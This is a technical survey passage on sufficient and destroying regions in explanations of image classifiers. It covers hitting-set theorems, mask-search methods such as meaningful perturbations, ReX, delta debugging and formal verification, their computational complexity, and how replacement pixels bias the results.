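The theorem comes from research on faulty machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, studied machines whose behaviour contradicts their design. He called a set of components a conflict set if they cannot all be working correctly, given what the machine did. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the behaviour. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

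One of his examples is a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the sum is two, so the circuit should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1. Instead it outputs 1 and 0. If both XOR gates worked, the sum digit would be 0, so they form a conflict set. If the first XOR gate, the second AND gate and the OR gate all worked, the carry would be 1, so these three form another. There are three diagnoses:

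- the first XOR gate
- the second XOR gate and the second AND gate
- the second XOR gate and the OR gate

Conflict sets correspond to sufficient regions, and diagnoses to minimal destroying regions. The first XOR gate belongs to both minimal conflict sets, so its failure alone can explain both wrong outputs. Similarly, if a classifier is monotone and all the sufficient regions of an image share a patch, the SDR is a single patch.

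Reiter's theorem also relies on a kind of monotonicity. Adding a component to a conflict set always gives another conflict set, because an extra assumption cannot remove a contradiction.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) applied Reiter's result to classifiers in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They proved that the abductive explanations of a prediction are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The theorem holds for every classifier, even if its scores are not monotone, because fixing more features never undoes the guarantee of an abductive explanation.

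The theorem can reveal overlooked explanations. In one example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The user skips long items and reads short ones if they start a new thread or have a known author. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, the prediction is "reads", and the paper gives "short and new" as the only abductive explanation. If that were the only one, then by the theorem, changing the thread alone would change the prediction. But the user still reads a short follow-up by a known author, so there must be a second abductive explanation, which is "short and known author". The contrastive explanations are the length alone, and the thread and author together.

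*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that the result also holds for definitions that only consider inputs within a fixed distance of the original. In the paper's example, the input has three numerical features, all equal to 1. The classifier returns class 1 if the first feature is between 0 and 2 and four times the first feature is at least the sum of the other two. Without a limit on distance, changing any one feature can change the class, so all three must be fixed to guarantee it. If the features may change by a total of at most 1, changing the first feature can still change the class, but fixing it is enough to guarantee the class. The smallest sufficient set therefore shrinks from three features to one, while the smallest set that can change the class has one feature in both cases.

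### When more of the image lowers the score

The scores of real image classifiers are not monotone, so the theorem doesn't apply to the SSR and SDR as Dabkowski and Gal defined them. Suppose that a photograph has three patches: a seal on the left, another on the right, and a sea lion in the middle. Either seal is sufficient alone at a threshold of 0.9, but if the sea lion is visible, the classifier needs both seals to prefer "seal" with enough confidence. The scores might be:

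| Visible | Score for "seal" | Sufficient? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.01 | no |
| left seal | 0.92 | yes |
| right seal | 0.92 | yes |
| sea lion | 0.01 | no |
| both seals | 0.98 | yes |
| left seal and sea lion | 0.55 | no |
| right seal and sea lion | 0.55 | no |
| everything | 0.93 | yes |

The left seal is an SSR. The right seal is an SDR, because hiding it leaves the left seal and the sea lion, which together score only 0.55. The two regions do not overlap, and the SDR has only one patch even though there are two disjoint sufficient regions, so both consequences of the theorem fail.

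The error in the proof would be the step from statement 2 to statement 3. With the right seal hidden, the visible part of the photograph is not sufficient, but it contains a sufficient region, the left seal. The reverse step is still valid, because if a region touches every sufficient region, what remains contains no sufficient region and so cannot be sufficient itself. For every classifier, then, each hitting set is destroying, but there may be smaller destroying regions that are not hitting sets.

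Kelly and Chockler note that their photograph of a ladybug also has a sufficient region and a necessary one that do not overlap. When only the small sufficient region and a few more pixels are visible, the top class is "eft". Hiding all the other pixels therefore changes the class from "ladybug" to "eft", so those pixels form a destroying region under the same-class rule that doesn't overlap with the small sufficient region. This destroying region covers most of the photograph, but it must contain a minimal one, which can't overlap with the sufficient region either. The smallest destroying region may still overlap with the sufficient region.

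Adding pixels to a region can lower its score even if those pixels seem to support the class. In Kelly and Chockler's photograph of a washbasin, one region scores 0.757. Adding pixels to it lowers the score to 0.6, although the network also classifies the added pixels on their own as a washbasin.

Averaging over many random replacements does not generally make the score monotone. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) discusses the probability that a prediction stays the same when some features are fixed and the others are random. For a single input, this probability can fall when another feature is fixed at its true value. Take a classifier with two binary inputs that returns 0 if the first is 1 and the second is 0, and returns 1 otherwise. We want to explain its output of 1 for the input (1, 1), and all four inputs are equally likely. With nothing fixed, the output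 is 1 with probability 0.75. Fixing the first input at 1 lowers this to 0.5, because the output is then 1 only if the second input is also 1. Fixing both raises it to 1.

Bassan and colleagues prove that the probability becomes monotone if one also averages over the inputs to be explained. In the two-input example, the average is 0.625 with nothing fixed, 0.75 with the first input fixed and 1 with both fixed. On average, knowing more about an input can't make its prediction harder to guess, though it can mislead for a particular input. But this average describes which features matter to the classifier in general, while the SSR and SDR concern one image.

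### How to guarantee an overlap

The left seal is sufficient only while the sea lion stays hidden. We can rule out such cases by requiring a region to be super-sufficient, meaning that it stays sufficient whatever else becomes visible. In the photograph with the sea lion, neither seal is super-sufficient alone, but the two together are, because they score 0.98 without the sea lion and 0.93 with it.

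A super-sufficient region overlaps every destroying region, for any classifier. Let S be super-sufficient and D destroying. If they shared no patch, X∖D would contain all of S and would therefore be sufficient. But D is destroying, so X∖D is not sufficient.

S and D must also overlap if we strengthen the condition on D instead, so that D and every region containing D are destroying, while S is only sufficient. If they did not overlap, X∖S would contain D and would be destroying, so S would not be sufficient.

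Bharti and colleagues prove the overlap for their own definitions, which are based on distances between outputs. Their proof also requires the permitted distance ε to be less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline. Otherwise, one output could pass both tests. If the original output is 0.97 and the baseline is 0.02, ε has to be less than 0.475. With ε = 0.5, an output of 0.5 would count as close to both, so the two sets could be disjoint without contradiction.

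Kelly and Chockler restore the overlap by testing a region in several contexts, meaning several versions of the rest of the image. Their proof considers the image with only the necessary region hidden, so the contexts must include this image. Testing the left seal on grey, blurred and noisy backgrounds would not be enough if all of them hide the sea lion.

They also compare regions that pass the test in several contexts with those that pass it when everything else is hidden. The lemma, as printed, places each multi-context region inside a single-context one, but the inclusion appears to be reversed. In the photograph with the sea lion, the two seals together are minimal among the regions that are sufficient in all contexts, and each seal alone is minimal when everything else is hidden, so the multi-context region contains the single-context ones. The direct proof of the overlap doesn't need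 this lemma.

With super-sufficient regions, the hitting-set theorem holds again, as does the overlap. A region touches every super-sufficient region exactly when the rest of the image is not super-sufficient, meaning that the rest either isn't sufficient or stops being sufficient when more patches become visible. In both cases, the patches still hidden form a destroying region inside the original one. So the regions that touch every super-sufficient region are exactly those that contain a destroying region, and the smallest of them are the SDRs. In the example, the only minimal super-sufficient region is the pair of seals, and the smallest regions that touch it are the two SDRs, the left seal and the right seal.

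It follows that if an image has k disjoint super-sufficient regions, its SDR contains at least k patches, even if the classifier is not monotone. Finding several disjoint regions that are only sufficient does not guarantee a large SDR. Super-sufficiency is much harder to verify than sufficiency, which can be tested with one edited image. In an image with 49 patches, a region of 9 leaves 40 others that can each be visible or hidden, so a complete check would require about 1.1 trillion edited images.

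## How the regions are searched for, and how hard the search is

Testing whether a region is sufficient takes one run of the classifier, but an image with n patches has 2ⁿ regions. For 49 patches, that is about 563 trillion. A computer that classifies 1,000 edited images per second would need almost 18,000 years to test them all. If each pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph is treated as its own patch, the number of regions has more than 15,000 digits.

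Testing the smallest regions first helps if the SSR is small. About 2.6 billion regions have nine patches or fewer, and testing them all would take the same computer a month. If none is sufficient, we learn only that the SSR has at least ten patches. All practical methods therefore test a small selection of regions.

### The deletion game and the preservation game

Fong and Vedaldi treat the mask as a set of adjustable numbers. Let m_i be the mask value at pixel i, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it, and let p(m) be the probability of the class for the edited image. Their two games are:

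Deletion game: minimise λ · Σ(1 − m_i) + p(m)

Preservation game: minimise λ · Σ m_i − p(m)

In the deletion game, λ is the penalty for removing a pixel. The program can lower the total by removing evidence, which reduces p(m), or by restoring pixels whose removal reduces p(m) by less than the penalty. In the preservation game, the penalty applies to the pixels that are kept. Neither formula contains a threshold for a confident classification.

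The program solves both games by gradient descent. At each step, it computes the derivative of the total with respect to every mask value, then moves each value slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Suppose λ is 0.01 in the deletion game, and raising a mask value would raise the probability at a rate of 0.03. The derivative of the total is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, so the program lowers the mask value, which hides more of the pixel. If the rate were 0.004, the derivative would be −0.006, and the program would raise the mask value and hide less of the pixel.

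For the network GoogLeNet, Fong and Vedaldi adjusted a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells and enlarged it eightfold. They ran 300 steps with λ = 0.0001, and added a smoothness penalty and small random shifts to discourage masks that work only because of quirks of the network. In their formula, the sum runs over the 784 cells of the coarse mask, so the penalty for removing the whole image is only about 0.08. Leaving the smoothness penalty aside, hiding a cell lowers the total being minimized if it reduces the probability by more than 0.0001. The mask can therefore include cells that matter very little.

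Gradient descent only considers small changes to the current mask, so it can get stuck. For example, the photograph with a seal in each half scores 0.97 in full, 0.94 without the left half, 0.93 without the right half and 0.01 without both. If the deletion game adds a penalty of 0.05 for each half removed, the totals are 0.97 for removing nothing, 0.99 for removing the left half, 0.98 for removing the right half and 0.11 for removing both. A search that starts from the full photograph and changes one half at a time stops immediately because removing either half raises the total, even though removing both would make it much lower. Gradient descent can fail in the same way if the probability barely falls when both halves fade a little.

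Fong and Vedaldi start from a different mask, which removes the smallest central circle whose removal suppresses the score by 99%. The program can then restore whatever doesn't need to be hidden, which probably helps when the evidence is redundant.

### How the answer depends on λ

Suppose an image has five patches, and we know the best score a region of each size can reach. The table shows the total in the preservation game for three values of λ, with the lowest total in each column in bold.

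| Patches kept | Best score | Total, λ = 0.4 | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | **−0.10** | −0.40 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.08 | **−0.68** | −0.84 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.29 | −0.61 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | −0.57 | **−0.89** |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.02 | −0.48 | −0.88 |

The best solution to the preservation game has one, two or four patches, depending on λ. At a threshold of 0.9, the SSR has three patches, and no value of λ produces it. Three patches do better than two only if λ is less than 0.03, the amount the third patch adds to the score, and better than four only if λ is more than 0.06, the amount the fourth patch adds. So even a perfect solution to the game can be insufficient or larger than the SSR, and tuning λ doesn't always fix this.

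### Fixing the area instead

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticised the earlier objective because it adds together the score, the size of the mask and its smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the masks.

One search method is to fix the mask's area and look for the highest-scoring mask of that area, repeat this for several areas, and then choose the smallest area whose best mask reaches a given score. In the five-patch example, this procedure finds the SSR. The best region with two patches scores 0.88, which is too low, and the best region with three scores 0.91.

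To fix the area, the program sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the share of ones equals the desired area. For a mask with ten values and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. If the sorted mask is six zeros followed by 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.20. This penalty also has a weight λ, but the program makes λ so large that the mask has almost exactly the required area, and the precise value of λ hardly affects the result.

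Fong and colleagues tested regions covering 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image on the network VGG16. They used the logit as the score and required the masked photograph to score at least as high as the original. For one photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the image already scored higher than the whole photograph. Hiding a region of about 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole photograph. Another version of the method searches for destroying regions. For each area, it looks for the region of that size whose removal lowers the score the most.

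Fong and colleagues' inference that no smaller mask can reach the required score would hold for an exact solution, but their program only approximates one. If the smallest suitable mask covers 11% of the image, the program returns one that covers 20%, because it doesn't test any area in between. It also considers only smooth masks, which excludes smaller regions of scattered pixels. Each mask comes from 1,600 steps of gradient descent, which may not find the best one. The six areas take 9,600 steps in total, 32 times as many as in the 2017 method.

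### Ranking pixels by responsibility

Gradient descent needs the network's derivatives, but the program ReX, which Kelly and Chockler use, needs only the top class for each edited image. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) ranks pixels by their responsibility for the class. If the smallest minimal sufficient region that contains a pixel has k pixels, the pixel's responsibility is 1/k. If no such region contains the pixel, its responsibility is 0.

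Computing this exactly would again require going through all the regions, so ReX works with larger parts of the image. If a part is sufficient alone, its pixels have a responsibility of 1, and if the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, the pixels in those parts have 1/5, as *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains. The search has the following steps:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and test the 14 combinations that show some of them but not all.
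2. Calculate the responsibility of each rectangle.
3. Divide the rectangles with high responsibility into four again, and repeat. If the classifier needs two rectangles together, keep one visible while dividing the other, then swap them.
4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all the parts have the same responsibility.
5. Start again with other random divisions and average the results.
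6. Starting with a blank image, reveal pixels from the highest responsibility to the lowest until the top class is the same as for the original.

The number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. Kelly and Chockler averaged over 20 divisions and needed about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and about 16 for Swin_t, a transformer, to find their various kinds of region. The method is fast because it discards low-responsibility rectangles early. Chockler and colleagues admit that such a rectangle could contain important pixels, but say they don't encounter this in practice.

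The last step guarantees that the region is sufficient under the same-class rule, but the region may not be minimal. Suppose patches 1 and 2 are sufficient together, and so are patches 3 and 4. All four then have a responsibility of 1/2. If ReX reveals them in the order 1, 3, 2, it stops with three patches visible, although it doesn't need patch 3. Real photographs can also have more than one sufficient region. For a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, the ranking had two peaks, one on each side of the person. Chockler and colleagues extracted two sufficient regions from it, the rear tyre and the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one.

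The size of the region depends heavily on the ranking. Kelly and Chockler also applied the same kind of extraction to rankings from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Averaged over three networks and all the datasets tested, the sufficient regions had about 2,200 pixels (4% of the image) with ReX and 7,000 (14%) with LIME. With Grad-CAM, they had about 2,600 pixels on ResNet50 and 30,500 on Swin_t. A large region can therefore be the result of a poor ranking rather than a sign that the classifier needs much of the image.

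Kelly and Chockler also use the ranking to find a destroying region, by hiding pixels in the same order until the class changes. This region can be larger than necessary. In the image where the two halves of a seal's face (patches 1 and 2) are together sufficient, and so are its flippers and tail (patches 3, 4 and 5), each face patch has responsibility 1/2 and each of the others has 1/3. Hiding patches in this order removes 1, 2 and one of the others before the class changes, whereas the SDR has only two patches, one from each group.

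### Delta debugging

Programmers use delta debugging to shorten an input that crashes a program while making sure that it still causes the crash. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses it to shorten an explanation while keeping the top class the same. In a convolutional network, the method sets some of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer to zero, rather than removing pixels. Feature maps are grids of numbers that record where the network has detected certain patterns. In a vision transformer, the method does the same to the numbers that represent each patch just before the last block.

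The search splits the units into two halves and tries removing each one. If the class stays the same, it discards that half and starts again with the rest. If removing either half changes the class, it splits the units into smaller groups, and eventually tries single units.

Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight units, of which the classifier needs only 2 and 4. Removing units 1 to 4 changes the class, but removing 5 to 8 doesn't, so the search discards 5 to 8. It can't remove {1, 2} or {3, 4}, so it tries single units and discards 1. Of the remaining units 2, 3 and 4, it can't remove {2, 3} or {4}, but it can remove 3. Removing either 2 or 4 would change the class, so the search stops.

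Searching M units takes about M log M tests in good cases and about M² in the worst case. A vision transformer typically has 196 patches, so the worst case is about 38,000 tests. Each test also takes little compute, because it runs only the last part of the network.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single unit changes the class. A smaller sufficient set may still exist elsewhere. In the seal image with two groups, the first split might be {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. If the search removes {1, 2} first, the class stays the same and the search ends with {3, 4, 5}, which is larger than the SSR. If the classifier isn't monotone, the result may also contain a smaller sufficient set.

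When units contribute to the logits independently, as in ResNet-50, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once. They state the same guarantee for this version, but it seems to need an extra condition. Suppose three units add 1, 1 and −1.5 to the lead of the top class over its only rival, so the lead is 0.5. Removing either of the first two would change the class, so the search keeps both. It then discards the third, and the lead rises to 2. Either remaining unit would now be enough on its own, so the result isn't 1-minimal, which a second pass would reveal.

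The methods offer different guarantees:

| Search | Guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| Testing every region in order of size | Smallest region |
| Deletion and preservation games | Neither smallest nor minimal, and the result may miss the threshold |
| Extremal perturbations | Smallest among smooth masks of the tested areas, but only if gradient descent finds the best mask for each area; otherwise neither |
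| ReX | Sufficient, but neither smallest nor minimal |
| Delta debugging | No single unit can be dropped; minimal if the classifier is monotone |

### Why there is probably no fast exact method

Complexity theory describes how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size in the worst case. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that is at most a fixed power of the size. Problems in NP are those where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, and coNP is the same but for "no" answers. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if we could solve any NP problem in a single step. The hardest problems in a class are called complete for that class. Most researchers believe that the complete problems for NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ are not in P, and that those for Σ₂ᵖ are harder than those for NP.

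*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* applies these classes to models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. For a given input and a number k, the paper considers two problems:

- Can we change the class by changing at most k features?
- Is there a set of at most k features that guarantees the class for all values of the others?

| Model | Smallest change | Smallest sufficient set | Checking one sufficient set |
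| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptron | P | P | P |
| Free binary decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | P | NP-complete | P |
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

We can prove that changing k features is enough to change a neural network's predicted class by running the network once on the changed input. A set of features is sufficient only if the class stays the same whatever values the other features take. If 30 binary features are free, they have about a billion combinations, so checking even a single set is hard.

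The gap in difficulty between the SDR and the SSR in the last row exists because a sufficient set must preserve the class whatever replaces the other pixels. With only one reference image, the gap disappears. Suppose that all pixels are black or white and that the reference image is the photograph with the two colours swapped. The SDR is then the smallest change to the photograph that removes the class, and the SSR is the smallest change to the reference image that produces it. We can check a proposed solution to either problem with one run of the model, so both are in NP.

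Kelly and Chockler do use masked images, but they study the different problem of deciding whether a given region is a minimal sufficient region. Chockler and colleagues had proved this problem coNP-complete, and Kelly and Chockler extend the result to necessary regions, complete regions and regions tested in several contexts. With one reference image, a single run of the classifier shows whether a region is sufficient. Checking that it is minimal is harder, because a classifier that isn't monotone might accept any of the smaller regions inside it, and a region of 20 patches contains more than a million of them. If just one of these is sufficient, the larger region isn't minimal, so a "no" answer is quick to check, as coNP requires.

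For a monotone classifier, checking whether a region is minimal is easy, but finding the SSR is still hard. The SSR is the smallest set that overlaps every destroying region. Finding such a set is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

Ignatiev and colleagues point out that their theorem on hitting sets leads to algorithms for listing both kinds of explanation. The theorem can also shorten the search for a smallest sufficient region (SSR). For a monotone classifier, the algorithm keeps a list of known destroying regions, finds a smallest set of patches that includes at least one from each, and tests whether that set is sufficient. If it is, it is an SSR, because every sufficient region must include at least one patch from each listed region. Otherwise, the patches outside the set form a destroying region, which the algorithm reduces to a minimal one and adds to the list.

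In the seal image with two groups, the search could go like this:

| Known minimal destroying regions | Smallest set that touches them all | Sufficient? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | empty | no |
| {1, 3} | {1} | no |
| {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {3} | no |
| {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 4} | {1, 2} | yes |

The procedure tests four candidates, plus the regions it tries while shrinking the destroying ones, and proves that no single patch is sufficient. The list can grow exponentially in the worst case. The complexity results also describe the worst case, so particular networks and photographs may be easier.

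### Certified sufficient regions

Verification programs can prove that a network gives the same class for every input in a given range, so they can certify that a region is sufficient for all permitted values of the other pixels. Recent work usually permits each of those pixels to change by at most ε, rather than take any value.

The basic algorithm starts with all pixels fixed and frees them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the class stays the same for all permitted values of the free pixels, that pixel stays free. Otherwise it is fixed permanently. One pass gives a minimal region, because fixing more pixels never undoes a guarantee. But the pass needs one proof attempt per pixel, and each attempt means solving an NP-complete problem.

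The order in which the algorithm frees pixels also affects which minimal region it finds. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in which {2, 3} is a minimal sufficient set, but {1} is also sufficient. An algorithm that frees feature 1 first can only find the larger set.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the proofs by merging neurons that behave similarly. For each class, the reduced network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. If the range for the predicted class lies above all the others, the region is sufficient for the original network too. If not, the program looks for an input that changes the original network's predicted class. If it finds none, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

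The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on GTSRB. With a limit of 100 seconds on MNIST, the regions averaged 204 of 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the basic algorithm.

Bassan and colleagues also checked regions from Anchors and SIS, two methods that look for sufficient regions without formal proofs. On each of the three datasets, at most 25% of these regions were sufficient, and on CIFAR-10 none of the SIS regions were sufficient. Their standard for sufficiency is much stricter than keeping the class with one reference image, so the failures don't show that the regions were wrong by the methods' own definitions.

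*FAME* removes the dependence on order by freeing many pixels at once. Two pixels can each be irrelevant alone but matter together, like the two seals, so it isn't safe to test pixels separately and free all those that pass. Boumazouza and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on how much each pixel can reduce the predicted class's lead. If the lead is at least 1 and the limits for four pixels are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the first three are safe to free together, because they can reduce the lead by at most 0.9.

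They used this method to produce what they describe as the first such explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Because the limits are conservative, the method may keep pixels that an exact verifier would free, so the result is minimal only relative to these limits.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) deals with networks that have hundreds of thousands of activations, the simple non-linear units between layers. Earlier work could find provably minimal regions only for networks with tens of activations or for inputs with few features. On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time while checking a pixel, and the basic algorithm then keeps that pixel even though it may be irrelevant. For an MNIST digit and a network with about 230,000 activations, the resulting region covered so much of the image that it explained very little.

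De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the pixels for which the verifier found a change of class from those for which it reached no conclusion. In the same image, the first group was small and showed a recognisable way to turn the digit into another. The two groups together form a region that is provably sufficient but may not be minimal.

These certificates cover small changes to the other pixels, not their removal. In the MNIST example, ε was 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so a white pixel could darken only to 0.75 and a black one could brighten only to 0.25. The rest of the digit therefore remained visible, so a certified region can be smaller than the SSR. If no such change to the whole image alters the network's classification, the certified region is empty, even though the network must use some part of the digit to recognise it.

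## How replacement pixels distort both regions

A classifier responds to replacement pixels as well as to the loss of the original ones. Dabkowski and Gal call this effect introduced evidence. For example, if we cover part of a photograph with plain green, the classifier may treat the green as grass and assign a higher probability to classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe".

Evidence introduced by the replacement pixels can change both the SSR and the SDR. A small piece of a giraffe's neck might be sufficient on a green background but not on a grey one. In a photograph of a seal, covering an empty stretch of beach with green might raise the probabilities of other classes. Because the probabilities of all classes sum to 1, this could push the score for "seal" below the threshold. The beach would then count as a destroying region even if the classifier had never relied on it.

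### No fill is neutral

A neutral reference image would give the classifier no reason to prefer any class. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) checked how close several reference images come to this by measuring the entropy of the classifier's output, −Σ p_c ln p_c. Entropy is highest when all classes have the same probability, and for 1,000 classes the maximum is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91.

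| Image | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain grey | 6.90 | 6.31 | 5.09 | 4.08 |
| Heavily blurred photographs (average) | 4.56 | 4.83 | 3.22 | 4.09 |
| Original photographs (average) | 1.73 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 1.09 |

ResNet50's entropy of 5.09 is equivalent to dividing its probability equally among about 160 classes, and GoogLeNet's 4.08 is equivalent to about 60. Plain grey is almost neutral for AlexNet, but ResNet50 and GoogLeNet favour some classes even when the image is blank. GoogLeNet's output is closer to neutral for random noise, with an entropy of up to 4.67, so the best replacement depends on the network.

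A fill that is nearly neutral over a whole image can still create patterns when it covers only part of it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in photographs and ran the convolutional network ResNet-50 on them. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Over many photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "carton". They call this missingness bias. Filling the squares with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels gave similar results.

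### Masks that leave the object visible

A search program can exploit such effects. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat". After they apply a mask whose effect a person can barely see, the classifier no longer recognises a tabby cat.

This is possible because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose that changing one pixel from black (0) to white (1) raises or lowers the log-odds of "tabby cat" by 0.02, and that each pixel differs from the reference image by 0.5. A mask value of 0.98 then moves a pixel by 0.01 and changes the log-odds by 0.0002. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and masking will lower the log-odds for about half of them. Applying the mask to only those 25,000 pixels lowers the log-odds by 5, for example from 3.5 to −1.5, which reduces the probability from 0.97 to 0.18.

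Allowing only mask values of 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. Replacing one of these pixels completely lowers the log-odds by 0.01, so replacing 500 of them, scattered over 1% of the photograph, has the same effect. About 130 would be enough to get below a threshold of 0.9. Those 130 pixels would be the SDR under the definition, even though replacing them hides nothing a person would notice. So a perfect search would not get rid of artefacts, and might find more than an imperfect one.

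Fong and Vedaldi found artefacts in their deletion masks for GoogLeNet. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp, unnatural shapes into the sky instead of deleting a pole. Replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise caused artefacts more easily than blurring them, because it allows sharper contrasts.

### Is the SDR more vulnerable than the SSR?

A mask can destroy a prediction of "seal" by introducing evidence for any of ImageNet's 999 other classes, but accidental evidence can help make a region sufficient only if it supports "seal" itself. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* gives this as the reason its maps of destroying regions contained more artefacts than its maps of sufficient regions.

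The comparison used a ResNet and two fills: the average colour and pixels from a generative model called CA-GAN. The difference was larger with the average colour. The evidence is mainly a few photographs, all of which the network classified correctly, and their maps.

The paper mentions another possible explanation, that background texture may be easier to generate than objects. When we test a small sufficient region, the generator mostly has to paint background, but for a destroying region it has to replace the object. This could make the maps of sufficient regions cleaner regardless of the number of rival classes. However, it can't explain the difference when pixels are replaced with the average colour, which doesn't involve a generator.

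Wagner and colleagues also found that destroying a prediction takes fewer pixels than preserving one. They suggest that a small change is often enough to switch the prediction from one breed of dog to another. A very small SDR isn't necessarily an artefact, since hiding the one feature that distinguishes two breeds is a legitimate way to change the label.

But another of their experiments suggests that replacement pixels can distort sufficient regions too. They took 1,000 photographs that a network classified correctly with a confidence of at least 0.995, and for each one chose the class that the network considered least likely. Starting from plain grey, the search revealed parts of the photograph to make the network predict this absent class. It succeeded for every photograph with all four networks. In one case, a network classified the revealed parts of a photograph of an agama, a kind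 of lizard, as "limousine" with a probability of 1. The search even worked with a black image in place of the photograph, for each of the 998 classes they tried.

When the program can set each pixel freely, it can evidently meet the requirement to support one particular class. But the experiment didn't penalize the size of the region, so it doesn't show that a *small* region can produce an absent class just as reliably.

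Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, report the opposite of the later comparison, with deletion giving better maps than preservation in their examples. They argue that a photograph always contains some evidence to delete, but if the network's original score for the class is low, it may be hard to raise the score without artefacts. This evidence is also visual, and it comes from a different network, GoogLeNet.

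Both findings may be right, because they concern different kinds of photographs. If the original score is high, the program can preserve it by keeping real evidence, and the large number of rival classes makes deletion the riskier test. If the original score is low, the program does better at the preservation game by creating false evidence. The SSR with a fixed threshold avoids part of this problem, since it only makes sense for photographs that originally reach the threshold.

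### Sufficient regions and mostly blank images

Testing whether a small region is sufficient has the disadvantage of replacing most of the image. If the region covers 5% of a photograph, this test replaces the other 95%, while testing whether the region is destroying replaces only the 5%. The sufficiency test therefore produces an image much less like anything in the training data.

Once Jain and colleagues had blacked out a quarter of the image, ResNet-50's predictions were largely irrelevant to what was still visible. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) also reports that missingness bias correlates strongly with the share of the input that is missing. In one of its examples, a vision transformer recognises a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes its answer to "healthy", although the tumour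 is still visible.

If the fill lowers a class's score in every edited image, whatever it covers, fewer regions are sufficient, so the SSR stays the same size or grows. More regions are destroying, so the SDR stays the same size or shrinks. If the fill raises the score instead, both effects are reversed. For example, if black patches make a classifier more likely to label scans as healthy, its SSR for "tumour" will tend to be too large and its SSR for "healthy" too small.

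SDRs that cover much of an image have the same problem as small SSRs. Jain and colleagues used Fong and Vedaldi's method to compute deletion masks for ResNet-50, with black squares as the fill. They then blacked out squares in the order given by the masks, and the predictions changed about as fast as when they chose squares at random. The black squares may have distorted the test as well as the masks, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the masks were useless.

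### Making artefacts harder to produce

Blur is the simplest improvement on a constant colour. A blurred copy has no sharp edges, so it is harder to create fine patterns by mixing it in. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, blur reduced ResNet-50's missingness bias but did not eliminate it. However, blur does not remove all the evidence it is meant to hide, and they could still roughly recognise images that were blurred all over. The remaining evidence usually makes the SSR smaller and the SDR larger, because the hidden parts continue to support the class.

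Another option is to switch at random between blurred and noisy-colour backgrounds, as Dabkowski and Gal do. A pattern that depends on one background will probably fail on another, and they found that the random choice greatly improved their masks. But a region has to work on average over many backgrounds, none of which resembles a real photograph.

The small random shifts in Fong and Vedaldi's search, which they call jitter, also make artefacts less reliable. In the tabby cat example, a shift would place the mask on different pixels, and replacing those is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. But jitter also prevents the mask from following an object's outline more precisely than the size of the shifts.

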